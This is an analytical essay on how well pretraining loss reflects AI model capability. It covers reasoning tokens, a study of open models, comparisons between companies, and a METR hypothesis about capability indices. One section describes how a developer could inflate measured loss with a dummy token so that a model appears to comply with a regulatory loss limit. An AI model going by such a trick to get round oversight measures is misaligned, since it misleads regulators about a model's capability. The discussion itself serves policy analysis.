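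Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains by reasoning before it answers. When a developer measures loss, the model predicts each token of the text without first writing out its reasoning. A model that needs several hundred tokens of working to solve a problem can use them on a test, but not when predicting code that someone else wrote. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI said in a post that such reasoning does not reduce perplexity.

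o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had extra training that pretraining loss was never meant to measure, so these examples don't refute the correspondence between loss and capability. They do show that even if the correspondence held perfectly for base models, we could not use it to rank the products people use.

How much progress happens this way? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated it for 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted this equation:

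ECI = a + b·(loss of the base model) + c·(release date of the finished model)

The coefficient c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two models have equal losses, the one released a year later is therefore expected to score about 7 points higher. Over the same period, the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, about twice as fast as models at a fixed loss.

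The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores, but the models cover a wide range of sizes, so this is weak evidence of its accuracy for two models with close losses. The date is only a stand-in for improvements in later training, and it would also reflect changes in pretraining data, which can alter a model's abilities at a given loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

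Ivanov's findings make it less likely that OpenAI's choice of code distorts a long trend. Ivanov measured losses on ordinary web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and the main result hardly depended on which one Ivanov used. Errors of a few hundredths of a nat between neighbouring models are still possible, and losses on individual datasets did not always agree as closely.

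### Setting a limit

Kaplan's other objections matter most for models close to a limit. According to oaoage, one is that a developer can change the reported loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the text used to measure it. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be very capable.

A much smaller change would be enough to get around a limit on loss. Suppose companies agree to keep their models' losses at or above 0.80 nats, and one of them has a model at 0.79. If the model gave 2% of its probability to a token that never occurs, every real token would lose 2% of its probability and the loss would rise to 0.81. The model would still rank the real tokens in the same order, and the developer could block the useless token when people used the model. The model would be just as capable but would appear to comply with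 the limit.

Nobody has accused a company of doing this, but honest choices, such as how much earlier code the model sees before each prediction, could also have effects of this size. A limit would therefore need fixed measurement rules and a margin for error. Even then, the loss would not be enough to decide which side of the limit a model 0.01 nats away belongs on.

The remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which oaoage reports could be more dangerous. The limit would also make loss less useful for ranking models. If every company stayed just above it, their base models would have nearly equal losses, and most of the differences between finished models would come from training that the loss doesn't measure.

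### Comparing companies

Nobody can tell from the published losses whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the better base model, because each company measures loss on its own code. If one company's code contains many standard passages that are easy to predict and the other's contains mostly unusual algorithms, the same model might have a loss of 0.5 nats on the first and 0.8 on the second. Differences between tokenizers would make the losses even harder to compare.

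oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Even this needs care, because a slope also depends on the text. If half of one company's tokens were so predictable that every model got them right, any improvement on the other half would lower the average loss by only half as much. The company's curve would look flatter than one measured on the harder half alone, although the models were the same.

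A change in how fast one company's loss falls is easier to interpret. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was already falling.

To compare the companies directly, someone would have to measure their base models' losses in bits per byte on the same text, which neither model had trained on. Ivanov did something close to this for open models. Such a test would make the losses comparable, but a small gap would still be poor evidence of which model was more capable, because the companies train on different data.

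### Why capability indices did not show the same break

If loss tracks ability, a sevenfold acceleration in the loss should show up in test results. However, Techkoll reports that METR found no break in the trend in early 2026 in either ECI or METR's own index, MCI (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

The indices and the loss had diverged before, in the opposite direction. ECI scores at the frontier began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, according to a comment by nostalgebraist on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong. The change came mainly from OpenAI's models, whose loss was nearly flat then. Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration only in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers introduced several changes within a few months around the 2024 acceleration: more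 reinforcement learning, more computing power for running models, and models that write out their reasoning. That makes it hard to tell which change raised the scores.

In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers offer a possible explanation for the mismatch in 2026. As Techkoll describes it, models differ in the base model's loss and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length or check their work. Models can use output tokens flexibly on ECI and MCI, so their scores can rise when either factor improves. The researchers suggest the balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models.

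An invented example shows how this could hide the break:

| Period | Gain from lower loss (points a year) | Gain from better use of tokens (points a year) | Total (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| From early 2026 | 14 | 2 | 16 |

The contribution from loss grows sevenfold, but the index keeps rising at the same rate. One weakness of the explanation is that it requires gains from using tokens to slow down just as the loss begins to fall faster. The two changes would have to mostly cancel, but they need not cancel exactly, because the indices are noisy enough to hide a modest break.

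METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a kind of note it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. Some earlier evidence is consistent with it. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of its four measures but none on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. However, Epoch AI suggests a different reason, that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks of this kind.

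Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving OpenAI's models from before and after February 2026 the same tests with a small, fixed limit on output tokens. If METR is right, these scores should follow the loss more closely than ECI does and should start to rise faster in early 2026. If they don't, the models may have improved more at predicting OpenAI's code than at the abilities the tests measure.
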